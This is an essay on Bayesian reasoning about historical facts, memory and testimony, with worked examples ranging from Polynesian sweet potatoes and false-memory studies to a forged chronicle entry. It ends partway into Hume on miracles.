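# Bayesian credence in historical facts: from direct experience to inferred events

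## What it means to give a past event a probability

Bayesian epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies how strongly a person should believe a claim and how that belief should change as evidence comes in. It is named after Thomas Bayes, whose paper on the subject appeared in 1763. Historians face the same problem when they ask whether a war took place, who wrote a letter or how many people a city could feed, because they have only surviving evidence such as documents, ruins, coins and bones. A Bayesian gives each possible answer a probability between 0 and 1 and revises it by the rules of probability when new evidence turns up.

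The probability a person gives a past event measures what that person knows about it. A battle either took place or it did not, but someone who doesn't know which can still give it a probability. The statistician David Spiegelhalter illustrates this with a coin in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, first published in 2024. He asks someone for the probability of heads before he flips, and hears "50–50". Then he flips, peeks, covers the coin and asks again. Most people hesitate, then grudgingly repeat their answer. Spiegelhalter has seen the coin, so his own probability for heads is now close to 0 or 1, but they are right to keep theirs at one half because they have learned nothing about how it landed.

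Philosophers call the uncertainty before the flip *aleatory* and the uncertainty after it *epistemic*. Uncertainty about the past is epistemic. Whether it can be given a probability depends on how one defines probability, as the historians Jew and Lavan explain in *Probabilistic Modelling in Ancient History*. Frequentists, whose view long dominated introductory textbooks, define an event's probability as how often it would occur in a long run of similar trials, so they consider it nonsense to speak of the probability that a fixed historical quantity had a given value. Subjectivists, or Bayesians, define probability as a person's degree of belief given all the information they have. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti summarized this view as "probability does not exist". He meant only that probability is not an objective property of the world, as Costa (2026) insists in *What De Finetti Really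 Meant When He Said "Probability Does Not Exist"*.

A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that obeys the rules of probability. One argument for obeying these rules uses bets. Hanti Lin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, imagines someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial, which add up to more than 1. This person is willing to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. The two bets together cost $105 and exactly one of them pays out, so the person is certain to lose $5.

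Someone's credence before taking a piece of evidence into account is the *prior*, and their credence afterwards is the *posterior*. Both terms are relative to that piece of evidence, so the posterior after one document is the prior for the next. Under the standard updating rule, *conditionalization*, a reasoner who learns E for certain should have a new credence in H equal to their old credence in H given E.

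### The theorem, in odds and in decibels

Bayes's theorem gives the value of that conditional credence:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence, and the upright bar means "given". The philosopher Aviezer Tucker's *Our Knowledge of the Past* (2004) illustrates the terms with historical cases, which Vridar's *Real Historians Do Bayes* (2013) goes through one by one. P(H) is the prior: before archaeologists dug up Troy, the probability that such a city fell in a twelfth-century BCE war was low. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. If George Washington was the first president, many contemporary papers should call him that, because governments produce a lot of paper and paper keeps well. P(E) is the probability of the evidence whether or not the hypothesis is true. It is high for an invitation to Washington's inauguration,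 which historians would expect to find. It is low for an invitation in King George's archives with a personal note from Washington hoping to see him there, and finding one would force historians to rewrite a good deal.

P(E) is awkward to estimate, and there is a way to get rid of it. Write the theorem a second time for the denial of H, divide one equation by the other, and P(E) cancels:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

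The *odds* of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. The last bracket is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of the evidence if the claim is false. The theorem is then a single multiplication: posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, even if the evidence looks striking.

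Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. Ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds expresses them in decibels, and the base-2 logarithm expresses them in bits. Ten decibels of evidence multiply the odds by ten, and one bit, which is about three decibels, doubles them.

| Credence | Odds | Decibels | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 9.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 20.0 | 6.6 |
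| 0.9999 | 9,999 to 1 | 40.0 | 13.3 |
| 0.999999 | 999,999 to 1 | 60.0 | 19.9 |

On the ordinary scale, 0.99 and 0.999999 look close together, but they are 40 decibels apart, twice the distance from 0.5 to 0.99. Raising a credence from 0.99 to 0.999999 takes further evidence that is about 10,000 times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. A credence of exactly 1 would be infinitely far up the decibel scale.

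Alan Turing and I. J. Good used measures of this kind in their codebreaking during the Second World War. In a note on Gelman's blog (Gelman 2015), Dan Kahan points out that they considered the updating step fairly trivial. They thought statistical practice lacked attention to the weight of the evidence, meaning the size of the likelihood ratio. The same applies to history, where settling on a likelihood ratio can be much harder than multiplying by it.

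### A crop in the wrong ocean

Tucker (2025), in *Historiographic Reasoning*, restates and extends the theory of his earlier book. One of his examples there concerns contact by sea between Polynesia and America before Europeans arrived. Canals Riera (2026), who reviewed the book for the journal *Diánoia*, summarises the case: the initial probability of such contact is quite low, and it rises significantly once one learns that Polynesians were already growing a certain crop. (The Spanish text has *patatas*, potatoes. The plant that archaeologists argue over is the sweet potato, which comes from the Americas.)

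The numbers in this example are invented to show the calculation. Suppose a historian starts with a credence of 0.05 in contact, which is odds of 1 to 19, or −12.8 decibels. If contact took place, the probability of finding traces of the crop in Polynesia from before the Europeans might be 0.5, since the voyagers might have carried nothing home, the plants might have died, or the remains might have rotted. If there was no contact, the probability might be 0.01, since seeds would have had to drift over the ocean or travel with birds, then take root where someone noticed them. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.01 = 50, or 17.0 decibels. The posterior odds are therefore 50 to 19, or 4.2 decibels, which is a credence of about 0.72.

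This result depends almost entirely on the 0.01. A botanist who thinks that drifting seeds are a fairly good explanation might use 0.1 instead. The likelihood ratio then falls to 5 and the posterior to about 0.21, so contact is again less likely than not. The historian and the botanist agree about the find and the prior, but disagree about how easily a sweet potato can cross an ocean by itself, which work on seeds could help to settle. I think the arithmetic is useful mainly because it shows where the disagreement is.

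### Historians who do not calculate

Tucker argued in 2004 that Bayesianism is "the best explanation of the actual practices of historians", though he does not suppose that historians calculate probabilities explicitly. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews takes the reasoning to be tacit, using rough orders of magnitude instead of exact figures. Tucker (2020), in *Philosophy of Historiography*, compares it to the grammar of a native language, because historians correct one another's faulty inferences even though they could not state the rule. His 2025 book keeps this thesis and adds a three-stage account of inference from several sources, along with standards of proof that vary with the stakes.

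A theory of what people do without noticing is hard to test. Tucker does make a definite claim in a passage quoted by the historian Richard Carrier, where he writes that Bayesian formulae can "predict in most cases the professional practices of historians". The Notre Dame reviewer was unimpressed by the general attitude and asked why philosophers should think they understand historians' work better than historians do. Perhaps good historical arguments can be written in Bayesian form, whatever the historian was thinking. This more modest version of the thesis avoids the reviewer's complaint, and it is enough for anyone who wants to use the theorem to check an argument.

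Myles Lavan would like historians of the ancient world to state their probabilities explicitly. Verbal descriptions of probability are imprecise. Spiegelhalter recalls that in 1961 American military chiefs gave the planned invasion of Cuba a 30 per cent chance of success, which became "a fair chance" in the report that reached President Kennedy. Single best estimates have a different fault. Lavan (2019) argues in *Epistemic uncertainty, subjective probability, and ancient history* that when a historian offers one for an ancient population, it already expresses a judgement about which value is most likely, but the historian's view of all the other values stays hidden or unexamined. He therefore presents explicit probabilities as an extension of what historians already do.

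Jew and Lavan illustrate this with the old question of how many people the grain of Attica, the territory of Athens, could feed in the classical period. Published best estimates run from 71,000 to 150,000. In 1988 Peter Garnsey gave a minimum, a likely and a maximum value for each of seven uncertain quantities, such as the barley yield and the share of land under grain. Setting all seven to their worst values and then to their best gives a range of 23,000 to 500,000, which is too wide to be useful. Three values for each of seven quantities make 2,187 combinations, and when a computer runs them all, more than 80 per cent of the results fall between 30,000 and 210,000. This method treats Garnsey's extreme values as no less likely than his "likely" ones and skips everything in between, so Jew and Lavan then replace the three values with full probability distributions and draw from those at random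 many times.

Netz (2024), in *History and Probability*, welcomed the approach but criticized one contributor to Jew and Lavan's volume for neglecting his priors. Gilles Bransbourg had estimated the Roman money supply and found it about as large as the usual estimate for the whole economy. Comparative evidence suggests that a pre-modern money supply seldom exceeded half the economy, so Bransbourg concluded that the economy must have been larger than people think. Netz replied that the evidence for the size of the economy is stronger than the evidence for the money supply, so the conflict should lower the money estimate more than it raises the estimate of the economy.

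### "It happened, so the odds are irrelevant"

Neil Godfrey, who writes the blog Vridar, warmly recommended Tucker's account in 2013. He still thinks Bayes's theorem is a fine tool for many hypotheses, but he now rejects it as a foundation for history. One of his two main complaints in *The Folly of Bayesian Probability in "Doing History"* (Godfrey, 2024) is that odds mean nothing once an event has occurred. Philip II of Spain probably thought his Armada was overwhelmingly likely to crush the English fleet, but this made no difference to what happened. *On Doing History with Jesus, Bayes and Carrier* (Godfrey, 2025) adds the example of a woman whose doctors had put her chance of contracting a terminal illness at 10 per cent. Once she contracted it, Godfrey argues, the 10 per cent no longer applied to her.

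As with the covered coin, the probability depends on the evidence a person has. Philip's odds rested on what he knew before the fleet sailed. A historian who has read the records of its defeat has different evidence and so a different credence, which does not contradict Philip's. The woman's 10 per cent was reasonable until the diagnosis raised it to almost 100 per cent. Carrier, who calls this confusion the fallacy of foregone probability, gives a medical example in which 2 per cent of people have a cancer, and a test detects it 95 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of healthy people. For a patient who tests positive, the prior odds are 2 to 98 and the likelihood ratio is 95, so the posterior probability is about 0.66. The patient already has the disease or does not, but 0.66 is still the right credence until more evidence comes in.

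Godfrey also objects that basic facts need no probabilities. In *Jesus Mythicism and Historical Knowledge, Part 2*, Godfrey (2024) sees no room for doubt that Japan bombed Pearl Harbor in December 1941. When readers objected that the probability is very close to 1 but not equal to it, he answered that it is 1. In his view, we know such events empirically, from sources we have checked, and this is a different kind of knowledge from a probability assessment, with no continuum between the two.

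Godfrey is surely right that nobody needs a calculation for Pearl Harbor. The idea of a separate kind of knowledge is harder to defend, and I think one of his own concessions defeats it. A commenter named Petr raised the theory that NASA faked the 1969 moon landing. Petr argued that the theory is extremely improbable but not impossible, so the landing must have a probability below 1 "for us, who only have the evidence that we have". Godfrey replied that Bayes is great for challenging conspiracy theories. But the credence that the landing was faked and the credence that it was real must add up to 1, so anyone who uses Bayes' theorem to give the hoax a tiny probability also gives the landing a very large one, on the same scale.

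Bayesians disagree about whether a coherent person may ever give a credence of exactly 1 to something that could have been otherwise. Canals Riera's chief reservation about Tucker's 2025 book is that it never mentions this or several similar disputes, which makes the field look far more settled than it is, though he finds the omission forgivable in 73 pages. The dispute that matters most for historians is over priors. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians also require it to be free from bias, which they usually take to mean spreading credence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason to do otherwise. Someone who began the Polynesian case at 0.0001 instead of 0.05, and accepted the same likelihood ratio of 50, would end up at about 0.005, and a subjective Bayesian would have no grounds for calling that person irrational.

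## How certain to be of your own experience and memory

A person's present experience is the obvious candidate for a credence of exactly 1, if anything deserves it. Suppose someone claims "it seems to me now that I see a page", "there is a page", and "I read that page last year". If the person were dreaming, the first claim would still be true, but the second would be false, although the experience might be exactly the same. The third can be wrong in more ways. The person may have read a different page, or a conversation about the page may have left a false impression of having read it.

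Claims about history are at least as far removed from present experience as the claim about last year. A reasoner therefore has to decide how much to lower their credence in moving from how things seem to how they are, and then to how they were.

### Does probability need something certain?

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis wrote in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946) that "if anything is to be probable, then something must be certain." A claim is probable relative to some evidence. If that evidence is only probable, it needs evidence of its own, and Lewis held that the series supports nothing unless it ends in a certainty. He thought reports of how things presently seem were certain in this way. Multiplying probabilities appears to support his view. If each claim has a probability of 0.99 given the one beneath it, the product after a thousand steps is about 0.00004.

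Hans Reichenbach objected in 1952 that this leaves out the chance that a claim is true even when the evidence for it is false. Suppose each claim has a probability of 0.99 if the one beneath it is true and 0.04 if the one beneath it is false. If the lower claim has probability p, the upper one has probability 0.99p + 0.04(1 − p). After a hundred such steps, the top claim's probability is about 0.80, whether the bottom claim is certainly true or certainly false. So a claim can be probable without resting on anything certain, though Lewis could still ask where the 0.99 and the 0.04 came from.

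In a passage that Godfrey quotes, Richard Carrier also treats experience as an exception, writing that "apart from the undeniables of immediate experience, all facts are theoretical". His example of an undeniable is that you see words in front of you now. But Godfrey thinks few historians would accept that experience is ever free of interpretation, and he denies that the world wars are "theoretical" for people who know them only from memorials and photographs.

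He has a point about interpretation. To see words, and not just marks, a person must already have recognised the marks as writing. Roderick Chisholm discussed a similar difficulty in 1942, using the example of a speckled hen. Someone who glances at the hen and says that it seems to have 48 speckles could easily be wrong, even though the claim concerns only their own experience. Vague reports such as "I seem to see a page" are much less likely to be wrong. Giving one of them a credence of 1 does little harm, but it also achieves little, because the inference that there is an actual page still needs a probability.

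### Keeping away from 0 and 1

The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against a credence of 0 or 1 for anything that logic alone doesn't settle. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Lindley would assign a small probability, perhaps one in a million, to the moon being made of green cheese, because a probability of zero would stay at zero even if astronauts came back with samples of the cheese.

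Eliezer Yudkowsky's *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* (2008) proposes that 0 and 1 should not count as probabilities. On a log-odds scale, measured in decibels, 1 is infinitely far up and 0 infinitely far down, so no finite amount of evidence can reach either. Yudkowsky does not assign probability 1 even to a die showing a number from 1 to 6, because it might land on its edge or a meteor might hit it.

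Ruling out credences of 0 and 1 conflicts with the axioms of probability, which require credences over a complete list of possibilities to add up to 1. For example, "the die shows 1 to 6 or it does not" has a credence of 1 whatever happens to the die. Yudkowsky admits that mathematicians would have to derive many theorems again without this total, and he would like to see someone do it. Lindley's version needs no new mathematics because it exempts truths of logic.

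Philosophers call a rule similar to Lindley's *regularity*, which says that any logically consistent claim should have a credence above 0. One argument for it, from John Kemeny and Abner Shimony in 1955, again uses bets. A person with a credence of 1 that there is a page will pay $100 for a bet that returns $100 if there is one. They cannot gain from this bet, and they lose $100 if they are dreaming. This argument is weaker than the usual betting argument, in which the loss is certain, because here a person who is right loses nothing.

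Regularity is also hard to maintain for continuous quantities, such as the bias of a coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who spreads credence evenly over every possible bias from 0 to 1, so the credence that the bias lies in some interval equals the interval's length. The claim that the bias is exactly 0.5 then gets credence 0, because a single point has no length, although the claim may well be true. Some philosophers respond by allowing infinitesimal credences, which are greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number. Historians can mostly ignore the problem, because they may ask on which day or in which year a ship sank but don't need the exact instant, and a day always has some length.

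### Why conditionalization never takes a certainty back

Regularity also conflicts with conditionalization, the standard rule for learning something for certain. The reasoner sets every possibility that contradicts the evidence to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor so that they add up to 1. Suppose a historian trying to identify the author of an anonymous pamphlet has a credence of 0.5 in Smith, 0.3 in Jones and 0.2 in Brown, then learns that Smith had died before anyone could have written it. The credence in Smith falls to 0, and those in Jones and Brown rise to 0.6 and 0.4. Jones is still one and a half times as probable as Brown, as he should be, because Smith's death has no bearing on which of the other two wrote it.

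Now suppose the record of Smith's death turns out to be a forgery. The historian would like to put Smith back on the list, but scaling up multiplies his credence by some number, and any number times zero is zero. The general proof is short. If P(H) = 1, all the credence in E lies inside H, so P(H and E) = P(E). Then

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = P(E) / P(E) = 1

for any E whose probability is above zero. If E has a probability of zero, the formula divides by zero and gives no answer at all.

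Godfrey mentions that the forged Hitler Diaries at first deceived Hugh Trevor-Roper, a historian who specialized in Hitler. If Trevor-Roper had conditionalized on the diaries being genuine, no test of the paper and ink could have changed his mind.

### The forgotten dinner

The difficulty arises with memory even when nobody has made a mistake. *Two principles of Bayesian epistemology* (Talbott 1991) gives the example of Bill, who is certain at half past six on 15 March 1989 that he is having spaghetti for dinner. A year later he has forgotten what he ate. Conditionalization cannot lower a credence of 1, so it requires Bill to remain certain that he had spaghetti. A sensible person in his position would instead base their credence on how often they eat spaghetti.

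Bill has lost his evidence that he had spaghetti without gaining any evidence against it, and the rule has no step for losing evidence. Starting at 0.9999 would not solve the problem, because the rule would keep him at about 0.9999 a year later, which is nearly as absurd.

Frank Arntzenius (2003) devised a stranger case in which the traveller forgets nothing. Guardians toss a fair coin to decide whether she goes to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by sea, they will replace her memory of the journey with a false memory of the mountains when she arrives. She knows all this. She goes by the mountains, and on the way she is certain of it. Once she arrives, her credence that she came by the mountains should drop to 0.5. Her memory of the mountains is genuine, but she would have had the same memory if she had gone by sea, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and her credence should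 match the odds of the coin.

Michael Titelbaum's repair, which builds on an idea of Isaac Levi's, lets a person's certainties shrink as well as grow. If two possibilities both fit everything the person is certain of at two different times, the ratio between the person's credences in them must be the same at both times. Suppose Bill's credence in spaghetti was 0.1 before he knew what was for dinner. When he forgets what it was, his credences for and against spaghetti return to a ratio of 1 to 9. A blog post on these puzzles, *Person moments make sense of anthropics*, offers the simpler suggestion of treating the beliefs of one's past self as "just another source of information". This seems the most useful approach for historical work, since it treats a memory like a letter from someone else. One asks how probable the memory would be if the event had happened, and how probable it would be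 if it had not.

### Jeffrey's rule

Conditionalization also assumes that experience makes some claim certain, which it often fails to do. Richard Jeffrey's example in 1965 was a gambler who looks at a cloudy sky and becomes more confident, though not certain, that the racecourse will be muddy. If the look raises the credence in E to some value q below 1, Jeffrey's rule gives the new credence in H as

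P′(H) = P(H | E) × q + P(H | not-E) × (1 − q)

The two conditional credences keep their old values, because the gambler learned something about the mud by looking but nothing new about how well a particular horse runs in it. When q is 1, the second term is zero and the rule becomes ordinary conditionalization.

Suppose a family has an undated letter with a smudged postmark and wonders whether a great-grandfather wrote it from the trenches. Let H be "he wrote it from the trenches" and E be "the postmark reads 1916". The family's credence in H is 0.8 given E and 0.05 given not-E. Before anyone examines the postmark, their credence in E is 0.3, so their credence in H is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.275. By lamplight the last digit looks like a 6, so their credence in E rises to 0.7 and their credence in H rises to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.575. The next day someone uses a magnifying glass and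 finds that the digit is almost certainly a 0. Their credence in E drops to 0.01, and their credence in H drops to 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99, or about 0.06. If the family had conditionalized on E after looking by lamplight, their credence in E would have become 1, and conditionalizing on what they saw through the magnifying glass could not have lowered it.

Jeffrey's rule doesn't specify how far a look should raise q. Jonathan Weisberg (2009) found a further problem, which he illustrated with a jelly bean that looks red. Before looking, a person treats the bean's colour as independent of the lighting. The rule leaves their credence in tricky lighting unchanged both given red and given not-red, so they still treat colour and lighting as independent after the look. If they then learn that the lighting was tricky, their credence in red doesn't change, though it should fall.

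One solution is to apply the rule to more specific possibilities, such as "red in good light" and "white in red light". For memory, this means asking in advance how often vivid memories are wrong. If someone raises q because a memory is vivid, without asking this, and later reads the experiments on memory, they will have the same problem as the person with the jelly bean.

### Williamson: the past itself can be evidence

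Timothy Williamson argues in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that a person's evidence is everything the person knows, not just experiences or things close to them, as this report has assumed so far. The probability of a claim is then its probability given all that knowledge. Anything known has a probability of 1, because a claim is certain given itself. Someone who knows that Japan bombed Pearl Harbor has that fact as evidence, not just impressions of books and newsreels from which to infer it.

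This gives Godfrey his probability of 1 for Pearl Harbor without putting facts on a separate scale. That probability can later fall, because people can lose knowledge. Williamson imagines seeing someone put a red ball and a black ball into an empty bag, so one knows that the bag contains a black ball. Someone then draws a ball 10,000 times, replacing it each time, and it is always red. One would no longer know that there was a black ball in the bag, so the probability that there was would fall below 1. The account also fits the case of Bill's spaghetti, which he knew about in 1989 but no longer knows about in 1990.

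Williamson's probabilities measure support from evidence, which need not match anyone's degree of confidence, so they are an awkward guide during an inquiry. A historian deceived by the forged Hitler Diaries will think his evidence includes the fact that they are genuine, but it does not, because he does not know that they are. The view also gives probability 1 to everything a person knows, from the attack on Pearl Harbor to the date of a minor treaty they once looked up. Credences below 1 are more useful for comparing the strength of claims about the past, even if Williamson is right about what evidence is.

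### A world five minutes old

In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Bertrand Russell considered the hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago, with people who "remembered" a past that never happened. He argued that events at one time don't logically require events at any other time, so no present observation can disprove the hypothesis. Tree rings can't disprove it, for example, because the world could have begun with the rings already in the trees.

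The hypothesis of a sudden beginning gives every piece of present evidence the same probability as an ordinary past does, so each likelihood ratio is 1 and the evidence leaves the odds unchanged. This is true only if the hypothesis includes the condition that the world began with whatever records an ordinary history would have left. If the world had begun in a random arrangement, there would be no reason for its records to agree. Twenty yes-or-no records of the same event, each set by a coin toss, would all agree about once in half a million times, and real records agree far more often than that.

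A low credence in the careful version must therefore come from the prior. One reason for a low prior is that describing the world's initial state requires all of ordinary history, and the hypothesis adds the further claim that none of that history happened. A second reason is that five minutes is arbitrary. A beginning six minutes ago or last Tuesday would be just as plausible, so the five-minute hypothesis gets only a share of the credence given to sudden beginnings. A third reason is that anyone who believed the hypothesis would have to give up nearly everything they had learned about how the world works, including whatever had made them think such a beginning possible.

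None of this would force a subjective Bayesian to give up a high prior on the hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago, because that prior is coherent. Russell thought the hypothesis logically tenable but did not suggest that anyone take it seriously. Historians can leave it aside in practice because whatever small credence it deserves reduces the credence of every event before the last five minutes in the same proportion, so it does not help them choose between two accounts of the same war.

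### What the memory experiments found

Ordinary errors of memory are a much larger worry. On the morning after the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in January 1986, Ulric Neisser and Nicole Harsch had 106 students at Emory University write down how they had heard the news. About two and a half years later, 44 of them answered the same questions. The researchers scored how well the two accounts matched on points such as where the students had been and who had told them. The average score was 2.95 out of 7, with eleven students scoring 0 and three scoring 7. Yet the students rated their confidence at 4.17 out of 5 on average.

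The errors tended toward television. Nine of the 44 students had originally said that they first heard the news from television, but 19 said so in their later accounts. If the accounts from the morning after were right, at most nine of those 19 later memories could be correct. When the researchers showed the students what they had first written, nobody recovered the original memory.

William Hirst, Elizabeth Phelps and colleagues (2015) followed people's memories of the attacks of 11 September 2001 for almost ten years in *A ten-year follow-up of a study of memory for the attack*. They distributed a survey within a week of the attacks and repeated it after 11, 25 and 119 months. An earlier paper from the project, *Long-Term Memory for the Terrorist Attack of September 11*, by Hirst, Buckner and colleagues, drew on more than 3,000 people in seven American cities. After the first year, people's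 accounts of how they heard the news matched their original accounts on roughly six details in ten. Most of the forgetting happened in that year, and the match rate changed little over the rest of the decade.

Hirst and colleagues also compared personal memories with memories of public facts about the attack. People tended to correct their mistakes about the public facts, but when their account of how they had heard the news changed, they were more likely to repeat the changed version than to return to the original. The difference makes sense, since television and newspapers keep repeating the number of planes but not where a particular person was standing. A personal story told the same way for nine years may therefore have changed in the first year after the attack.

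In these studies the event was real and only the remembered details changed. In 1995 Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell tried to give people a memory of an entire event that had not happened. They told 24 people a false story of having been lost in a shopping mall as a child, and six came to report some memory of it. *Lost in the mall again* (Murphy, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment in Ireland with 123 people. An older relative of each participant supplied true childhood stories and confirmed that the participant had never been lost in a shopping centre. The researchers excluded another 63 people whose relatives said they might have been. Participants read three true stories and the false one, wrote down what they remembered, and then discussed all four in two interviews over the following weeks. The interviewers pressed them in a friendly way for more detail.

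Coders judged that 35 per cent of participants had a false memory by the second interview, up from 15 per cent at the written stage. Only 14 per cent of the participants themselves said they remembered the event. Another 52 per cent did not remember it but believed it had happened. When the researchers revealed that one story was false and asked which, 85 per cent identified it.

The coders judged the true stories in the same way, so their counts from the second interview also give likelihood ratios:

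| Coders' judgement | True events (368) | False event (123) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full memory | 223 (61%) | 10 (8%) | 7.5 |
| Partial memory | 98 (27%) | 33 (27%) | 1.0 |
| No memory | 47 (13%) | 80 (65%) | 0.2 |

A full memory was about seven and a half times as common for a true event as for the false one. A partial memory was equally common for both, so under these conditions it was no evidence that the event had happened. The conditions were unusual, since relatives chose the true stories and someone made up the false one. An unprompted memory should be stronger evidence.

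Critics think the 35 per cent is far too high. Andrews and Brewin, in *Lost in the Mall?*, checked the transcripts for six core details of the story, such as crying and meeting an elderly woman. On average, people with supposed false memories explicitly recalled fewer than two. A fifth of those with full memories and 58 per cent of those with partial ones did not recall being lost. About half described something that might really have happened to them on another occasion. Drouin, Ross and Cornelius (2025), in *Current state of 'lost in the mall'*, report that on this analysis the true rate could be as low as 4 per cent.

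Kimberley Wade, Loftus and colleagues replied in *Still Lost in the Mall* that people also build memories of real events from mixed material, so a borrowed detail does not make a false memory true. Murphy and Greene (2025), in *Who Got Lost in the Mall?*, objected to the choice of details. One of the six was the child's age, which nobody with a full false memory had mentioned. Their objection is fair, because a stricter test would also disqualify many memories of true events. But Andrews and Brewin are probably right that some participants were remembering another time they were lost. If that accounts for half the false memories, the ratios for full and partial memories roughly double, to about 15 and 2, which still leaves a partial memory as weak evidence.

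The plausibility of the event also matters. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, a systematic review, includes a small study by Kathy Pezdek and colleagues in which 3 of 20 people accepted a false story about being lost in a mall and none accepted one about receiving an enema. People seem to need a reasonable prior for an event before they begin to remember it.

People can also lower their credence while the memory remains. *Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up of the Irish participants after the researchers had told them the truth. Thirteen still said they remembered being lost, but nine of those no longer believed it had happened. Similarly, the psychologist Jean Piaget could vividly picture his nanny fighting off a kidnapper, even after he learned that she had made the story up.

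### This morning's breakfast and a phone call ten years ago

Someone might remember eating porridge this morning and also vividly remember a sister phoning with terrible news ten years ago. The figures for the porridge are guesses, and those for the phone call roughly follow the September 11 study. If 40 per cent of memories of how people heard such news change, and a quarter of the changed ones become a phone call from a sister, then someone who heard the news another way has a 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 chance of having this memory.

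| | Porridge this morning | Phone call ten years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Probability of the memory if true | 0.98 | 0.6 |
| Probability of the memory if false | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood ratio | 490 | 6 |
| Posterior | 0.998 | 0.6 |

The memory of the phone call may well feel stronger than the memory of the porridge, but it still deserves a credence of only about 0.6. The whole scene deserves less. If the person also remembers standing in the kitchen while it rained, and the call, the kitchen and the rain each have an independent probability of 0.6, the chance that all three are right is about 0.22. Whether the terrible event took place is a separate question, which newspapers can settle.

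More evidence can raise the credence in both cases. An oat-crusted bowl in the sink might be 18 times as probable when the person has had porridge as when they have not. That raises the credence in the porridge to about 0.9999, leaving aside the chance that the calculation rests on a mistake. A diary entry from the same night could raise the credence in the phone call from 0.6 to about 0.993, if the entry is 90 times as probable when the call took place as when it did not, and the person has not reread it since. Having told the story every year adds almost nothing, because people repeat a changed memory as readily as an accurate one.

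By next year the person will probably have forgotten the porridge, as Bill forgot his spaghetti. If nobody has written it down, the credence should then go back to 0.5.

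## How much one document or witness should count

*Testimony*, meaning any report of an event by a person, spoken or written, needs a likelihood ratio just as the remembered phone call did.

The harder part is estimating how probable the report would be if the event had not happened, because false reports come about in several ways. The writer may have been mistaken or lied. A forger may have written the document in someone else's name. The text may have begun as fiction, or a later reader may have inserted the passage into a genuine text. Copyists also introduce errors.

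For each possibility, a historian can ask how probable it was, and how likely it would then be to produce this exact report. Suppose a town chronicle records, in its entry for 1540, that the town hall burned down. The invented numbers below are for the case where there was no fire that year.

| Origin of the false entry | Probability that it happened | Probability that it would produce this entry | Product |
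|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake about the year or the town | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| Lie | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| Forgery of the whole chronicle | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| Fiction taken for a record | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Later insertion | 0.02 | 0.007 | 0.00014 |

The products add up to a 0.0005 probability of finding the entry if there was no fire. If there was a fire, the chronicler might have left it out or the page might have rotted, so the probability of finding the entry might be 0.5. The likelihood ratio is then 1,000. If town halls burned down in about one year in 200, the prior odds of a fire are 1 to 199 and the posterior odds are about 5 to 1, a credence of 0.83.

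A probability of 0.2 that the chronicler made a mistake of this kind lowers the credence in the fire only a little, because the mistake could have concerned so many other buildings and years. A motive to lie can lower it much more. If the town was begging the king for lower taxes in 1540, the probability of a lie might be 0.1, and the probability that the lie would be about the town hall burning down that year might be 0.05. The total probability of a false report of this fire then rises to 0.0054, and the credence in the fire falls to about 0.32.

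Tucker argues in *Miracles, historical testimonies, and probabilities* (2005) that historians ask whether a past event explains the surviving testimony better than rival explanations do, rather than examining the event's probability in isolation.

A forger tries to write what a genuine author would have written. Correct names and dates that the forger could have looked up are therefore about as probable in a forgery as in a genuine document, and do little to show that it is genuine. Mistakes are more informative. The Donation of Constantine claims to be a fourth-century decree in which the emperor grants the pope power over Rome and the western empire. In 1440 the scholar Lorenzo Valla pointed out, among other faults, that it mentions "satraps", Persian governors who had no place in a Roman decree. If such a word had a probability of 0.001 in a genuine decree and 0.1 in a forged one, it would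 multiply the odds of forgery by 100.

Once historians accept that the Donation of Constantine is a forgery, its likelihood ratio for the grant itself drops to about 1. Someone who wanted the pope to have the power it describes could have forged the decree whether or not Constantine had made the grant. The ratio might even be slightly below 1, since a real grant would have left less need for a forgery.

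A small chance of forgery also limits how strongly a document can support a claim. If the historian of the burned town hall could rule out every source of error except forgery, the likelihood ratio would be 0.5 / 0.00005 = 10,000. The ratio could go no higher without better evidence that the chronicle is genuine, however honest and careful the supposed chronicler was.

### Hume's rule and Price's newspaper

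The Scottish philosopher David Hume proposed a rule for weighing testimony in his essay "Of Miracles" (1748). When someone reports a miracle, one should consider which is less likely, that the event happened or that the witness is lying or mistaken, and "always reject the greater miracle". Hume also held that testimony loses force as the reported event becomes more unusual. He cited a Roman saying about a story too incredible to believe even from Cato, who was famous for his honesty.

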